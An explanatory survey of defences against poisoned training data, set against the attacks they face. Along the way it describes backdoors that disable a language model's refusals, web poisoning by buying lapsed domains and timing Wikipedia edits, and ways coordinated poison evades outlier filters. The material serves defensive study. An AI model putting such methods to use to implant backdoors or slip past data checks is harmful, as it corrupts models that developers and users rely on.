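# Defences against poisoned training data: outlier detection, robust training and federated learning, and their known limits

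## What is data poisoning, and what would a defence have to stop?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training samples to change how a machine-learning model behaves after training. The model learns its rules from examples, usually labelled ones, so anyone who supplies some of the examples has some influence over the rules. The attacker does not need access to the computers that run the finished model.

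The spam filter SpamBayes is a simple case. It learns from a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail, then scores each new message by how often its words appeared in each pile. As Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, an attacker can spoil the filter just by sending junk messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail. These messages are correctly labelled as spam, but the filter learns from them that ordinary business vocabulary is a sign of spam, and it starts sending genuine mail to the junk folder.

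Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory, though rarely. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives three cases. Users corrupted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new submissions after their release, so attackers could poison them by submitting data. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. Most of the evidence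 comes from experiments in which researchers play the attacker.

### What ordinary testing reveals

The attack on SpamBayes is indiscriminate, meaning that it lowers the model's accuracy in general. NIST calls this availability poisoning, since the aim is to make the system useless. Developers normally hold back some data from training and use it to measure the finished model's accuracy. An indiscriminate attack that works will usually show up in that measurement, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, although by then the developer has already paid for the training. But if the test messages arrive through the same mailbox as the training messages, the attacker may have corrupted the test data too.

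A targeted attack changes a model's behaviour on chosen inputs or topics while its ordinary performance stays normal. One example in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues is Venomave, an attack that makes a speech recognition system misidentify one particular digit spoken by one particular person. If a developer tests such a system on 10,000 recordings and the target is one of them, the attack lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the variation between two training runs on clean data. More often the target is not in the test set, and the attack does not lower the measured accuracy.

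A backdoor is a targeted attack whose effect appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a visual pattern or some other feature. (Many publications, including the NIST taxonomy, list backdoors separately and use "targeted" only for attacks without a trigger.) In the first published example, BadNets (2017), the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it assigned any image with the patch to it but classified ordinary images normally. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Ordinary test data do not contain the trigger, so a model with a working backdoor can still score perfectly on them.

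Any of these attacks may also use clean-label poison, meaning samples whose labels look correct to a human reader. Sometimes the attacker has no choice, because someone else assigns the labels. With malware classifiers, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside tools then label it. With images, the attacker can make changes too slight for a reviewer to notice and leave the label alone. Clean-label backdoors survive a human check of the labels, but Vassilev and colleagues note that they typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors with false labels.

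*AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, offers a rule of thumb for telling an attack from the natural ageing of a model. Gradual change in performance suggests that the world has moved away from the training data, and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. The rule is reasonable for indiscriminate attacks, but it misses a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered, because such a backdoor produces neither kind of change.

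### What the attacker controls and knows

The poison budget is the amount of training data that the attacker controls, expressed as either a share or a count. One hundred poisoned messages are 1% of a collection of 10,000 but only 0.001% of a collection of ten million. If an attack's success depends on the share, larger collections are safer, and a developer can dilute the poison by adding clean data. The NSA and its partners recommend this when the poisoned samples are few. If success depends on the count, adding clean data helps little, and a larger training set mostly makes the poison easier to hide. The answer may vary with the attack and the model, but in a 2025 experiment, one kind of backdoor in language models needed about 250 poisoned documents whether the model was small or many times larger.

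The attacker's budget also limits which defences make sense. A guarantee that holds when at most 2% of the data is malicious does not cover 3%, and one that holds for up to ten bad samples does not cover eleven. A claim that a defence works is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's budget.

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send the model queries. Many attacks fall between these extremes. Against SpamBayes, for example, an attacker with a sample of the victim's legitimate mail can match its vocabulary, and an attacker without one can use a dictionary of likely words. Attackers can also build poison against a model of their own, and it sometimes also works against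 the real one.

An evaluation of a defence should above all consider whether the attacker knows how it works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. Suppose a mail filter discards unusually long messages before training. It may remove every message from an earlier attack that used long ones, but an attacker who knows about the filter can send more messages and keep each one short. Testing the filter only on the earlier attack measures how well it works against attackers who don't know about it, and a published defence may also face attackers who do.

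Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers who propose a mitigation to try to break it themselves. They concede that this is hard and slow, and that defences usually look very powerful at first but soon fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They also complain that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so papers rest on different assumptions and their results are often impossible to compare. This is a good reason to be careful with any single percentage in the literature on defences.

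### Three measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to inputs from outside the attacker's target class and counts how many the model assigns to that class. It helps to run the same inputs through an unpoisoned model, since it will also misclassify some of them that way.

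Two further measures of a filter are its recall, the share of poisoned samples it removes, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean samples it removes by mistake. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% screens a million documents, of which 200 are poisoned. It removes 180 poisoned documents and leaves 20, but it also removes about 10,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the discarded documents is poisoned, so anyone who reads them to learn about the attack will mostly read clean text.

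Whether the filter succeeded in this case depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs. If it needs 100, a recall of 90% stops it. If 20 are enough, the attack still works, and 10,000 clean documents have been lost for no benefit. The proper test is to train a model on the documents the filter leaves, then measure the attack success rate again, along with accuracy on ordinary inputs. Many evaluations report recall because it is easy to compute, but it does not measure how well the filter protects the model.

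### How poison gets in

The web gives attackers their largest opening. Many collections of images and captions are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys a lapsed domain on the list and changes what it delivers, so later users download something different from what the curator saw. Frontrunning exploits sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before a snapshot and have the change included before volunteers remove it.

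Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out both methods in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). The NSA and its partners, citing investigations from that year, report that about $1,000 would in many cases have bought enough lapsed domains for effective poisoning, and $60 would have been enough in the cheapest cases, such as the image collection COYO-700M. Malicious editors could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. These figures are estimates of what an attacker could have done to particular collections as they stood in 2023. Since then, the situation has changed mainly in that the countermeasures have become official advice. Curators are advised to publish a fingerprint of every file, and sites such as Wikipedia are advised to randomise the order of their snapshots or freeze edits long enough for review. The agencies still described both methods as viable and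 straightforward threats in May 2025. Vassilev and colleagues add a newer concern, that the ready-made tools artists use to protect their work by poisoning image data could also be used maliciously.

Poisoned data can also come from people whom the developer has invited to contribute. Developers of language models hire large numbers of annotators to write model answers or to say which of two answers they prefer, and a dishonest annotator can use either task to poison the data. A given number of bad samples makes up a larger share of the data in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specialised set. In federated learning, where clients train on their own data and a server combines the results, a malicious client controls its samples, their labels and the update that it sends. Goldblum and colleagues observe that this attacker has complete control over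 a small part of the data but little idea of what the other clients hold.

Some of these routes can be closed without any statistics. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. If the curator publishes a hash for each item, the downloader can recompute it and discard whatever does not match. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces the files there, but it also discards files that their owners have innocently resized. Provenance records show where each sample came from and who has altered it since; the NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to past ones. Access control limits who can change the stored data. These checks establish that a sample is the one the curator accepted and that it came from its stated source, but not that it was harmless in the first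 place. A document that was already poisoned when the curator accepted it will match its hash, and a malicious annotator with a valid login will pass every access check. For material crawled straight from the web, there is often no accepted original to compare with.

### What official guidance recommends, and what it concedes

For poisoning in general, the NIST taxonomy recommends cleaning the training data, using more robust training methods and protecting the data with conventional security measures. Its guidance is more tentative for more specific attacks, and it describes targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against". For generative models trained on web data, it suggests checking hashes and filtering, but notes that finding poison in a very large corpus may be very difficult. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no legal standard.

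The NSA sheet is more practical and more optimistic in tone. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addressed it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The sheet recommends several measures against malicious samples, including anomaly detection before training, regular data cleaning, secure training pipelines, and groups of separate models that vote, on the theory that poison may reach only some of them. For crawled data, it suggests accepting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many sites at once. The sheet lists federated learning under techniques for preserving privacy rather than under measures against poisoning.

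In discussing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, the NSA and its partners concede that they cannot currently prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data at web scale, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that cannot examine crawled data not to use it until some infrastructure of trust exists. This advice is sound, but developers who need web data are still expected to filter it, with no agreed way of doing so.

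European law makes part of this advice mandatory for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, in the July 2024 text reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires security measures for these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate the training data or poison pre-trained components. The Act's recital on cybersecurity, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the systems' providers responsible for taking suitable measures.

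The article doesn't specify a technique or a level of protection. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the Act gives little indication of what may be appropriate, and refers readers to the same NIST document that calls targeted poisoning very hard to stop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and a guide to its reasoning, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists deferred dates for high-risk systems among the changes.

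### Where a defence can act

Goldblum and colleagues describe poisoning as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training, which means finding the model that best fits the clean and poisoned samples together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses which of the samples they could get into the training data will make training produce the desired misbehaviour. A defender can interfere at either level, by restricting what gets into the training data or by changing how training responds to it.

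In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort defences into those that act before, during and after training. Before training, an outlier filter scores each sample by how unusual it is and removes the highest-scoring ones. During training, robust training methods limit the influence of any one sample or small group, so that poison the filter misses should do less harm. After training, defences inspect or repair the finished model, often using a small set of data known to be clean.

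In federated learning, the server has no access to the training samples, so it cannot filter them before training begins. In each round, it receives client updates, which are the changes to the model that each participant proposes, and combines them. A defence on the server must therefore act at that step, using a rule for combining updates that a minority of malicious clients should not be able to control.

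## How does outlier filtering look for poisoned data, and what does it catch?

Outlier filtering discards training samples that look too different from the rest. A sample that closely resembles the clean data adds little to what the model already learns from that data. To change the model, an attacker has to add samples that differ from the clean ones in some respect, and the filter should remove them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) give this intuition in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, although their aim is to defeat such filters.

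The argument does not define "different". A junk message full of business vocabulary contains words that are unusual for spam, so counting words may expose it. But a photograph with a small patch in one corner is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to the original. Most work on outlier filters has gone into finding a measure by which poisoned samples look unusual and clean ones do not.

### The recipe and five classical scores

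Filters of this kind share a recipe with four steps:

1. Fit a description of normal data, such as the average of each class.
2. Score every sample by how badly it matches that description.
3. Set a threshold and drop the samples that score above it, for example the top 5% of each class.
4. Train the model on the rest.

The defender does not know which samples are poisoned, so the description in step 1 is based on clean and poisoned data together. Even when step 3 catches every poisoned sample, it can also remove many clean ones. If 50 of the 5,000 samples in a class are poisoned and the filter drops the top 5%, it removes 250 samples, and at least 200 of them are clean.

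Koh and colleagues tested five scores, which cover most of the older approaches. In the formulas below, x is the list of numbers describing a sample, y is its label, and μ_y is the average of all samples with that label. For two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, the averages are μ₊ and μ₋.

| Score | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | How far the sample lies from the average of its class | ‖x − μ_y‖ |
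| Distance along the line between centres | The same distance, counting only the direction that leads from one class centre to the other | abs[(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)] |
| Training loss | How badly a model θ, trained on all the unfiltered data, fits the sample | ℓ(θ; x, y) |
| Distance from a low-rank subspace | How much of the sample is left over after describing it with the few directions (the columns of V) that account for most of the data | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ |
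| Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour | How far away the k-th closest other sample is | ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖ |

Distance to the class centre weights all directions equally, so when there are many directions it can miss a large shift in one of them. Suppose each sample consists of 1,000 numbers, clean samples vary independently with variance 1 in each, and the poisoned samples are shifted by 6 units, or six standard deviations, in one direction. The squared distance of a clean sample from the centre averages 1,000, with a typical spread of about 45. The shift adds only 36 on average, so most poisoned samples fall within the normal range of clean ones.

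Measuring only along the line between the centres avoids this problem if the poison is displaced along that line. Koh and colleagues note that a linear classifier's training loss works in much the same way, except that training picks the direction. The subspace score assumes that clean data vary in only a few main ways, just as word counts tend to rise and fall together in messages on the same subject. Koh and colleagues keep just enough directions to explain about 95% of the squared variation. The nearest-neighbour score, which they compute with k = 5, needs no assumption about the overall shape of the data. It finds isolated samples but can miss a tight group of similar ones.

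All five scores can work on raw inputs, but Goldblum and colleagues consider this effective only for simple data with few dimensions. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles differ in nearly every pixel, and two sentences with the same meaning may have no word in common. For images and text, researchers therefore began scoring the neural network's internal representations instead.

### Clustering what the network computes

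A neural network turns each input into a series of internal lists of numbers, called representations. The later representations mostly contain the information the network uses to make its decision. A backdoor trigger strongly predicts the label the attacker wants, so training tends to amplify its effect on these later representations. A trigger that covers only a few pixels of an image may account for a large part of the image's representation.

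Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), relies on a related observation. A stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign may both get the label "speed limit" from a poisoned network, but for different reasons. In one case the network responds to the features of a stop sign together with the sticker, and in the other to the features of a speed-limit sign. The method has the following steps:

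1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the output of its last hidden layer for every training sample.
3. Take each class separately and compress these outputs to about ten numbers per sample.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, a standard procedure that groups nearby points.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender must decide whether either is poisoned. The simplest test compares their sizes. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, with 70/30 as the worst case, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. Another test, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data. In the most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify that cluster's samples. If the network assigns more of them to some other class than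 to their labelled class, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

The experiments used handwritten digits, American traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for the same clustering on raw pixels. It made no errors on the traffic signs, with 15% or 33% of the stop-sign class poisoned, or on the reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned. Chen and colleagues also merged several digits into one class to see whether the clusters would follow natural differences instead, and accuracy stayed above 99.8%. The two faster tests, silhouette score and cluster size, were less reliable. For a varied class of warning signs, the silhouette score was 0.09 both without poison and with 30% poison. The clusters split 55/45 without the poison and 71/29 with it, but some clean digit classes had split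 70/30, so a 71/29 split alone is weak evidence of poisoning. Reclassification detected the poison clearly, since the new network assigned only 1% of the suspicious samples to the class on their label.

These shares of poison are large. Chen and colleagues could not insert a backdoor into the traffic-sign model with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so testing the defence against smaller shares there would have been pointless, but many later attacks need much less. They did not test an adaptive attack. They saw no obvious way around the method and called for further work.

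### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses the same kind of representation but looks for a direction in which the samples of a class are unusually spread out. If a class contains two groups with different averages, the spread is greater along the line between those averages. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the direction of greatest spread, so the defender does not need to know that line in advance.

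In symbols, let R(xᵢ) be the representation of sample i, R̄ the average over its class, and v the direction of greatest spread. The outlier score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in a class, removes 1.5 times that many samples from every class, taking those with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch. With a limit of 250 per class and ten classes, this rule discards 3,750 samples, of which at most 250 are poisoned if the attacker has targeted a single class.

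Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took images of one class, added a small mark (a pixel, an X or an L), labelled them as another class, and put 250 or 500 of them in the training set. Before filtering, the attack success rate ranged from 74% to almost 100%. In 27 of the 36 runs tabulated for their main network, the filter left at most one poisoned image. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%.

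In one of the less successful runs, the filter removed only 77% of the poisoned images, leaving 57 of 250. These were too few for the attack to work, and its success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean network.

Tran and colleagues also tested simpler measures. The signal was too weak to detect in raw pixels, and the length of the representation only partly separated the two groups, much as expected from the arithmetic for 1,000 directions. The filter still removed nearly all the poison when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, which increases the natural spread. These results made the method a standard point of comparison, but the experiments are now eight years old, and the attacks combined visible marks with false labels and were not designed to avoid the filter.

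### How much poison does it take to show?

The variance of a class, its average squared distance from the mean, can be calculated for any direction. If a share ε of the samples is poisoned and displaced by a distance Δ, and each group has variance 1 in that direction, then the variance of the mixture is

1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

In the earlier case, clean samples have variance 1 in every direction and the poison is displaced by 6 units. With 5% poison, the variance in the direction of the displacement is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71. The variance in every other direction is still close to 1, so the filter picks the right direction. Along it, the poisoned samples lie nearly 6 units from the average and the clean ones typically about 1, so the scores separate the two groups well.

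With 0.1% poison, the same formula gives a variance of only about 1.04. In 50,000 samples of 1,000 numbers each, chance alone will produce a variance of about 1.3 in some direction. The filter then picks that direction, which is unrelated to the attack, so the poison scores no higher than anything else. The 50 poisoned samples are just as far from the clean average as before, but there are too few of them to raise the variance above what chance produces.

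Real data varies much less evenly than the data in this example. For clean bird images in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the two largest singular values, which measure spread along the top two directions, were 1,194 and 1,116. Adding poisoned plane images raised the largest to 1,613. A much smaller group of poisoned images might not have changed which direction had the most spread.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the score separates the two groups, except for a small fraction of each, if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. With σ² = 1, this means a distance of about 11 units at a 5% share (a squared distance of 120) and about 77 units at 0.1%. The example with 6 units therefore falls outside the guarantee, although the filter would probably still work. The condition is conservative because the proof covers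 data of almost any shape.

This matters for the large collections used to train language models. If a backdoor requires about 250 documents, as in the 2025 experiment described earlier, those documents make up 0.1% of a collection of 250,000 and a far smaller share of a web-scale collection.

### SPECTRE: correcting for natural variation

SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, is designed to make a weak signature visible by first evening out the natural variation in the data. In a class of car photographs, for example, differences in camera angle can hide the smaller effect of a trigger. SPECTRE estimates how the clean samples vary and rescales the representations so that clean data would have about the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. An ordinary estimate would include the variation that the poison causes and scale that down too, so SPECTRE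 uses a robust estimate, designed to change little when a minority of the samples is corrupt.

It then scores the samples by a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). The score is

τᵢ = (Xᵢ − μ)ᵀ U (Xᵢ − μ)

where Xᵢ is the rescaled sample, μ is the mean, and U is a matrix that gives more weight to directions with more variance. A setting controls how steep the weighting is. At one extreme all directions count equally, which gives the ordinary squared distance, and at the other only the top direction counts, as in spectral signatures. Values in between help when the poison spreads over several directions.

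Other researchers have had mixed results with SPECTRE. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports a test of it against an attack called DOORPING, using small synthetic training sets condensed from larger ones. The testers made the task easier by applying SPECTRE only to the class they had attacked. It worked well in some cases on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection. They concluded that it was not a reliable defence against their attack. Condensed data are unusual, so this is weak evidence of how SPECTRE performs on ordinary training sets.

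### Filters for text

The two representation methods can also be applied to text and computer code, since any neural network produces representations. For code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) cites earlier work in which spectral signatures had high detection rates on simple models, both for fixed triggers and for triggers generated from a grammar. Some of that work ranked samples along several directions because the first did not always reveal the poison. The attacks can succeed with little poisoned data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every configuration tested reached a 100% attack success rate, including those with a poisoning rate of 1%.

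Other text filters examine the words. The simplest counts words or phrases and flags those that are unusually common or occur almost only under one label. A trigger has to recur in the poisoned samples for the model to learn it, so an invented word that appears in hundreds of negative reviews will stand out. In the film-review experiment, Chen and colleagues summarised each cluster by its main topics. The trigger, a made-up signature, appeared at the top of the suspicious cluster's summary, alongside "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. Counting works less well when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, because names, slogans and legal boilerplate also recur in clean text.

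Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and for a text of n words the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wordᵢ given the preceding words))

A random string in a sentence gets a very low probability and raises the sentence's perplexity. ONION, one of the defences applied in the 2023 study of code models, uses this to find single suspicious words by deleting each word in turn and checking whether the rest becomes more fluent. A perplexity filter is easy to run on a large collection, but it also flags unusual clean text, such as tables, dialect or program code, and is unlikely to flag poison written in fluent prose.

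A language model can also act as a judge. The defender gives it a sample, such as a question and its answer, and asks whether the answer fits or whether anything looks manipulated. The judge can catch a wrong label or an answer that ignores the question, which word counts and perplexity both miss. But it usually checks one sample at a time, so it cannot detect that the same odd but plausible remark occurs in 200 others. It also takes far more computation per document than counting words.

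### Filters for images with captions

In datasets of captioned images, filters can also check whether each image matches its caption. CLIP, a model trained on such pairs, maps images and texts into a shared space, where a matching picture and caption lie close together. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how curators already use this check at scale. The LAION project downloaded some 12 to 15 billion pairs and kept 5.85 billion after removing, among others, pairs with similarity below a threshold. A standard baseline in DataComp, a benchmark for data selection, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. These filters were designed to improve quality, but they also remove crude poison, such as a picture of a dog with a caption about a lorry.

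Gupta and Passerone propose a detector that learns what particular attacks look like, instead of learning what normal data look like as an outlier filter does. They train ordinary classifiers on representations of clean images and of images altered by three known attacks, and report the best results with a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. This approach needs examples of poison to train on, and they suggest adding another detector for each new attack.

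### TraceGuard

The strongest recent results for image-text data come from *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026). It extends the argument at the start of this section to the whole set of poisoned samples. Each pair may look plausible, but together the pairs have to push the model towards the same behaviour, which should leave traces across the set.

TraceGuard computes six features with a fixed CLIP model, so the defender does not have to train on the suspect data first. Several features compare an image-caption pair with its neighbours. The filter finds the ten images most similar to the pair's image and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption, then finds the ten most similar captions and checks their images. If an attacker has put one concept's captions on another concept's pictures, the image's neighbours and the caption's neighbours will not match. Another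 feature records how often the caption's most common phrase occurs in the collection, and another measures how much better the caption would fit its neighbours with one phrase deleted.

No single feature exposes every attack, and a rare but harmless pair may have an extreme value on any of them. So the filter converts the values to ranks, combines them into five rankings, and counts how many of these place a pair in the top 10%. It looks for a cut-off that separates pairs with high counts from the rest, then adjusts which pairs to remove, for instance by adding lower-ranked pairs that contain the same suspicious phrase. The amount removed depends on the collection, so the defender does not have to guess how much of it is poisoned.

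Li and colleagues tested 19 attack configurations and gave each equal weight in the averages:

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.44% | 5.38% |
| VDC (a vision-language model as judge) | 46.90% | 23.04% |
| CLIPScore (similarity of image and caption) | 36.54% | 4.55% |
| Detect-CLIP (density of the neighbourhood) | 7.41% | 3.76% |

They also trained models on the filtered data. The attack success rate, or the nearest equivalent for the task, was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. To test whether discarding data was enough in itself, they removed the same number of pairs at random in three of the configurations. In one of these, which used an attack called BadCLIP++, the attack success rate was 88.8% after random removal and 4.2% after filtering with TraceGuard.

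High recall did not always stop the attack. Against ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, the team removed the poison that the filter had found and kept all the clean data, and the rate was still 79%. When they removed all of the poison, it fell to 1.6%. The remaining 9% was enough for the attack to work, unlike the 57 leftover images in the CIFAR-10 run.

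TraceGuard's developers ran these tests themselves, and their code had not yet been released when the paper appeared. The 98.44% does not include any attack designed against TraceGuard. Li and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks separately, on three of the 19 configurations, with an attacker who knows how the filter works. For BadCLIP++, changing both images and wording reduced recall to 1% in the worst cases, but the attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time even without any defence. For an attack called Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative wordings reduced recall from 100% to 12.67% without weakening the attack itself, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

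The team's other stress tests also qualify the average. When they varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard missed all of it at each of the four non-zero rates below 5%, while removing 10% of the data. In the main comparison it had caught all the BadCLIP++ poison, even though the removal figures there imply a share of only about 0.3%. Detection evidently depends on more than the share of poison, probably including the make-up of the rest of the collection. On collections with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the pairs when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several. A defender therefore cannot conclude that there was an attack just because TraceGuard removed a tenth of the data.

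### What every filter assumes

All these filters depend on most of the data being clean, because they estimate what is normal from that same data. If poisoned samples outnumber clean ones in a class, the class centre moves towards the poisoned samples and the clean ones become the outliers. Activation clustering has the same problem when it treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. Chen and colleagues say that an earlier outlier defence becomes significantly less effective without a trusted clean dataset, and that attackers can do more damage once 30% or more of the data is poisoned.

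Filters that work class by class assume that poisoned samples are a minority within each class, which is stricter than assuming they are a minority of the whole dataset. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, poison making up 0.1% of the total can match the number of clean samples in one class. A trusted set of clean data reduces this problem because the defender can fit the description of normal data to that set alone. Goldblum and colleagues describe a filter that does this with one outlier detector per class, but collecting enough trusted data is often difficult.

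Outlier filters also assume that poisoned and clean samples are separable in the space where the score is computed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where the representations do not separate well. Tran and colleagues did detect single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, so the result seems to depend on the network and the score as well as the trigger.

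*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had nearly the same representations as clean images of the target class, which left no gap for the filter to detect. The researchers applied it to 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, specified which class to examine, and set the filter to flag about 135 images. For most of the pairs of classes they tried, none of the flagged images was poisoned. In the best case, the filter found almost half of the poisoned images.

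## Why can poisoned data pass an outlier filter?

An attacker can get past an outlier filter with samples that look ordinary by the filter's measure but still change the model, as the hidden-trigger images did. Koh and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that the problem is more general, when their attacks got past all five classical scores.

### Five filters against an informed attacker

In their experiments, the attacker sees the clean training data and the test data, knows how the defender trains, and may add poisoned samples amounting to at most 3% of the clean data. The defender filters out 5% of each class and then trains a linear classifier, which decides between two classes by adding up weighted features. Since a real attacker might not know which filter the defender will use, Koh and colleagues tested the same poison against each of the five filters separately. They counted an attack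 as successful only if it raised the test error considerably under all five.

| Data | Clean training samples | Test error without poison | Test error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

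On the Enron data, 3% is about 124 messages. Even 1%, or about 41 messages, raised the error to 13%.

The filters did protect the digit data. When Koh and colleagues left out the filter that measures distance along the line between the class centres, 1% poison raised the error to 4%. They don't know why some datasets are so much easier to attack, but they suspect the two text collections are vulnerable because they have many features (5,116 and 89,527 word counts) and because a linear rule cannot separate their classes as cleanly.

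### Poisoned samples can make one another look normal

The simplest example uses the nearest-neighbour score, which here is the distance to the fifth-closest other sample. If an attacker submits six identical messages, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score. A genuine but unusual email with no near copies scores higher and is more likely to be among the discarded 5%.

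Concentrated poison also weakens the subspace score and the loss score. A large enough cluster of poisoned samples can pull one of the subspace filter's main directions towards itself. Fitting a hundred stray samples that sit together reduces the total training loss much more than fitting a single stray sample, so the model tends to fit the group and its samples have low loss.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear classifiers, an attacker loses no influence by concentrating the poison in a few places. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class, meaning one with no dents or holes. The attacker can then use copies of just two poisoned samples inside those regions, one per class, to produce any model that many different ones could, without using more poison. In practice the accepted regions shift a little as poison arrives, which the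 theorem ignores. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, because near copies have almost the same effect.

Outlier detection works well for errors that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings or typing mistakes, because these errors rarely agree with each other. Poisoned samples come from one attacker, who can coordinate them so that they do agree.

### Staying inside the threshold

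Filters based on class centres are harder to fool in this way because a small share of poison cannot move the average of a class very far. The filter's boundary stays almost where it would be on clean data, but this means an attacker who has the clean data can calculate the boundary in advance and search inside it for the most harmful samples. Koh and colleagues found that recalculating the boundary as the poison changed made their attack only slightly stronger.

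There can be a lot of room inside the boundary. In the earlier example, each clean sample consists of 1,000 independent numbers with variance 1, and its squared distance from the centre is about 1,000. A poisoned sample that lies 1 unit above the average on every number also has a squared distance of 1,000, so its score is perfectly ordinary. If such samples make up 3% of the class, they move the average by 0.03 on each number, and by

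0.03 × √1000 ≈ 0.95

units overall. That is about as much as a typical clean sample varies in that direction. With only one number per sample, the same share of poison would move the average by 0.03 units.

A filter that looks for the direction of greatest spread would find this crude poison at once. But if the clean numbers follow bell curves, a sample's probability depends only on its distance from the centre, so even a perfect model of the clean data would rate the poison as typical. Each poisoned sample is plausible on its own, and the harm comes from adding many that are shifted in the same direction. Koh and colleagues give this kind of data as a reason to doubt that more sophisticated outlier detectors will solve the problem.

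### Poison that the model fits well

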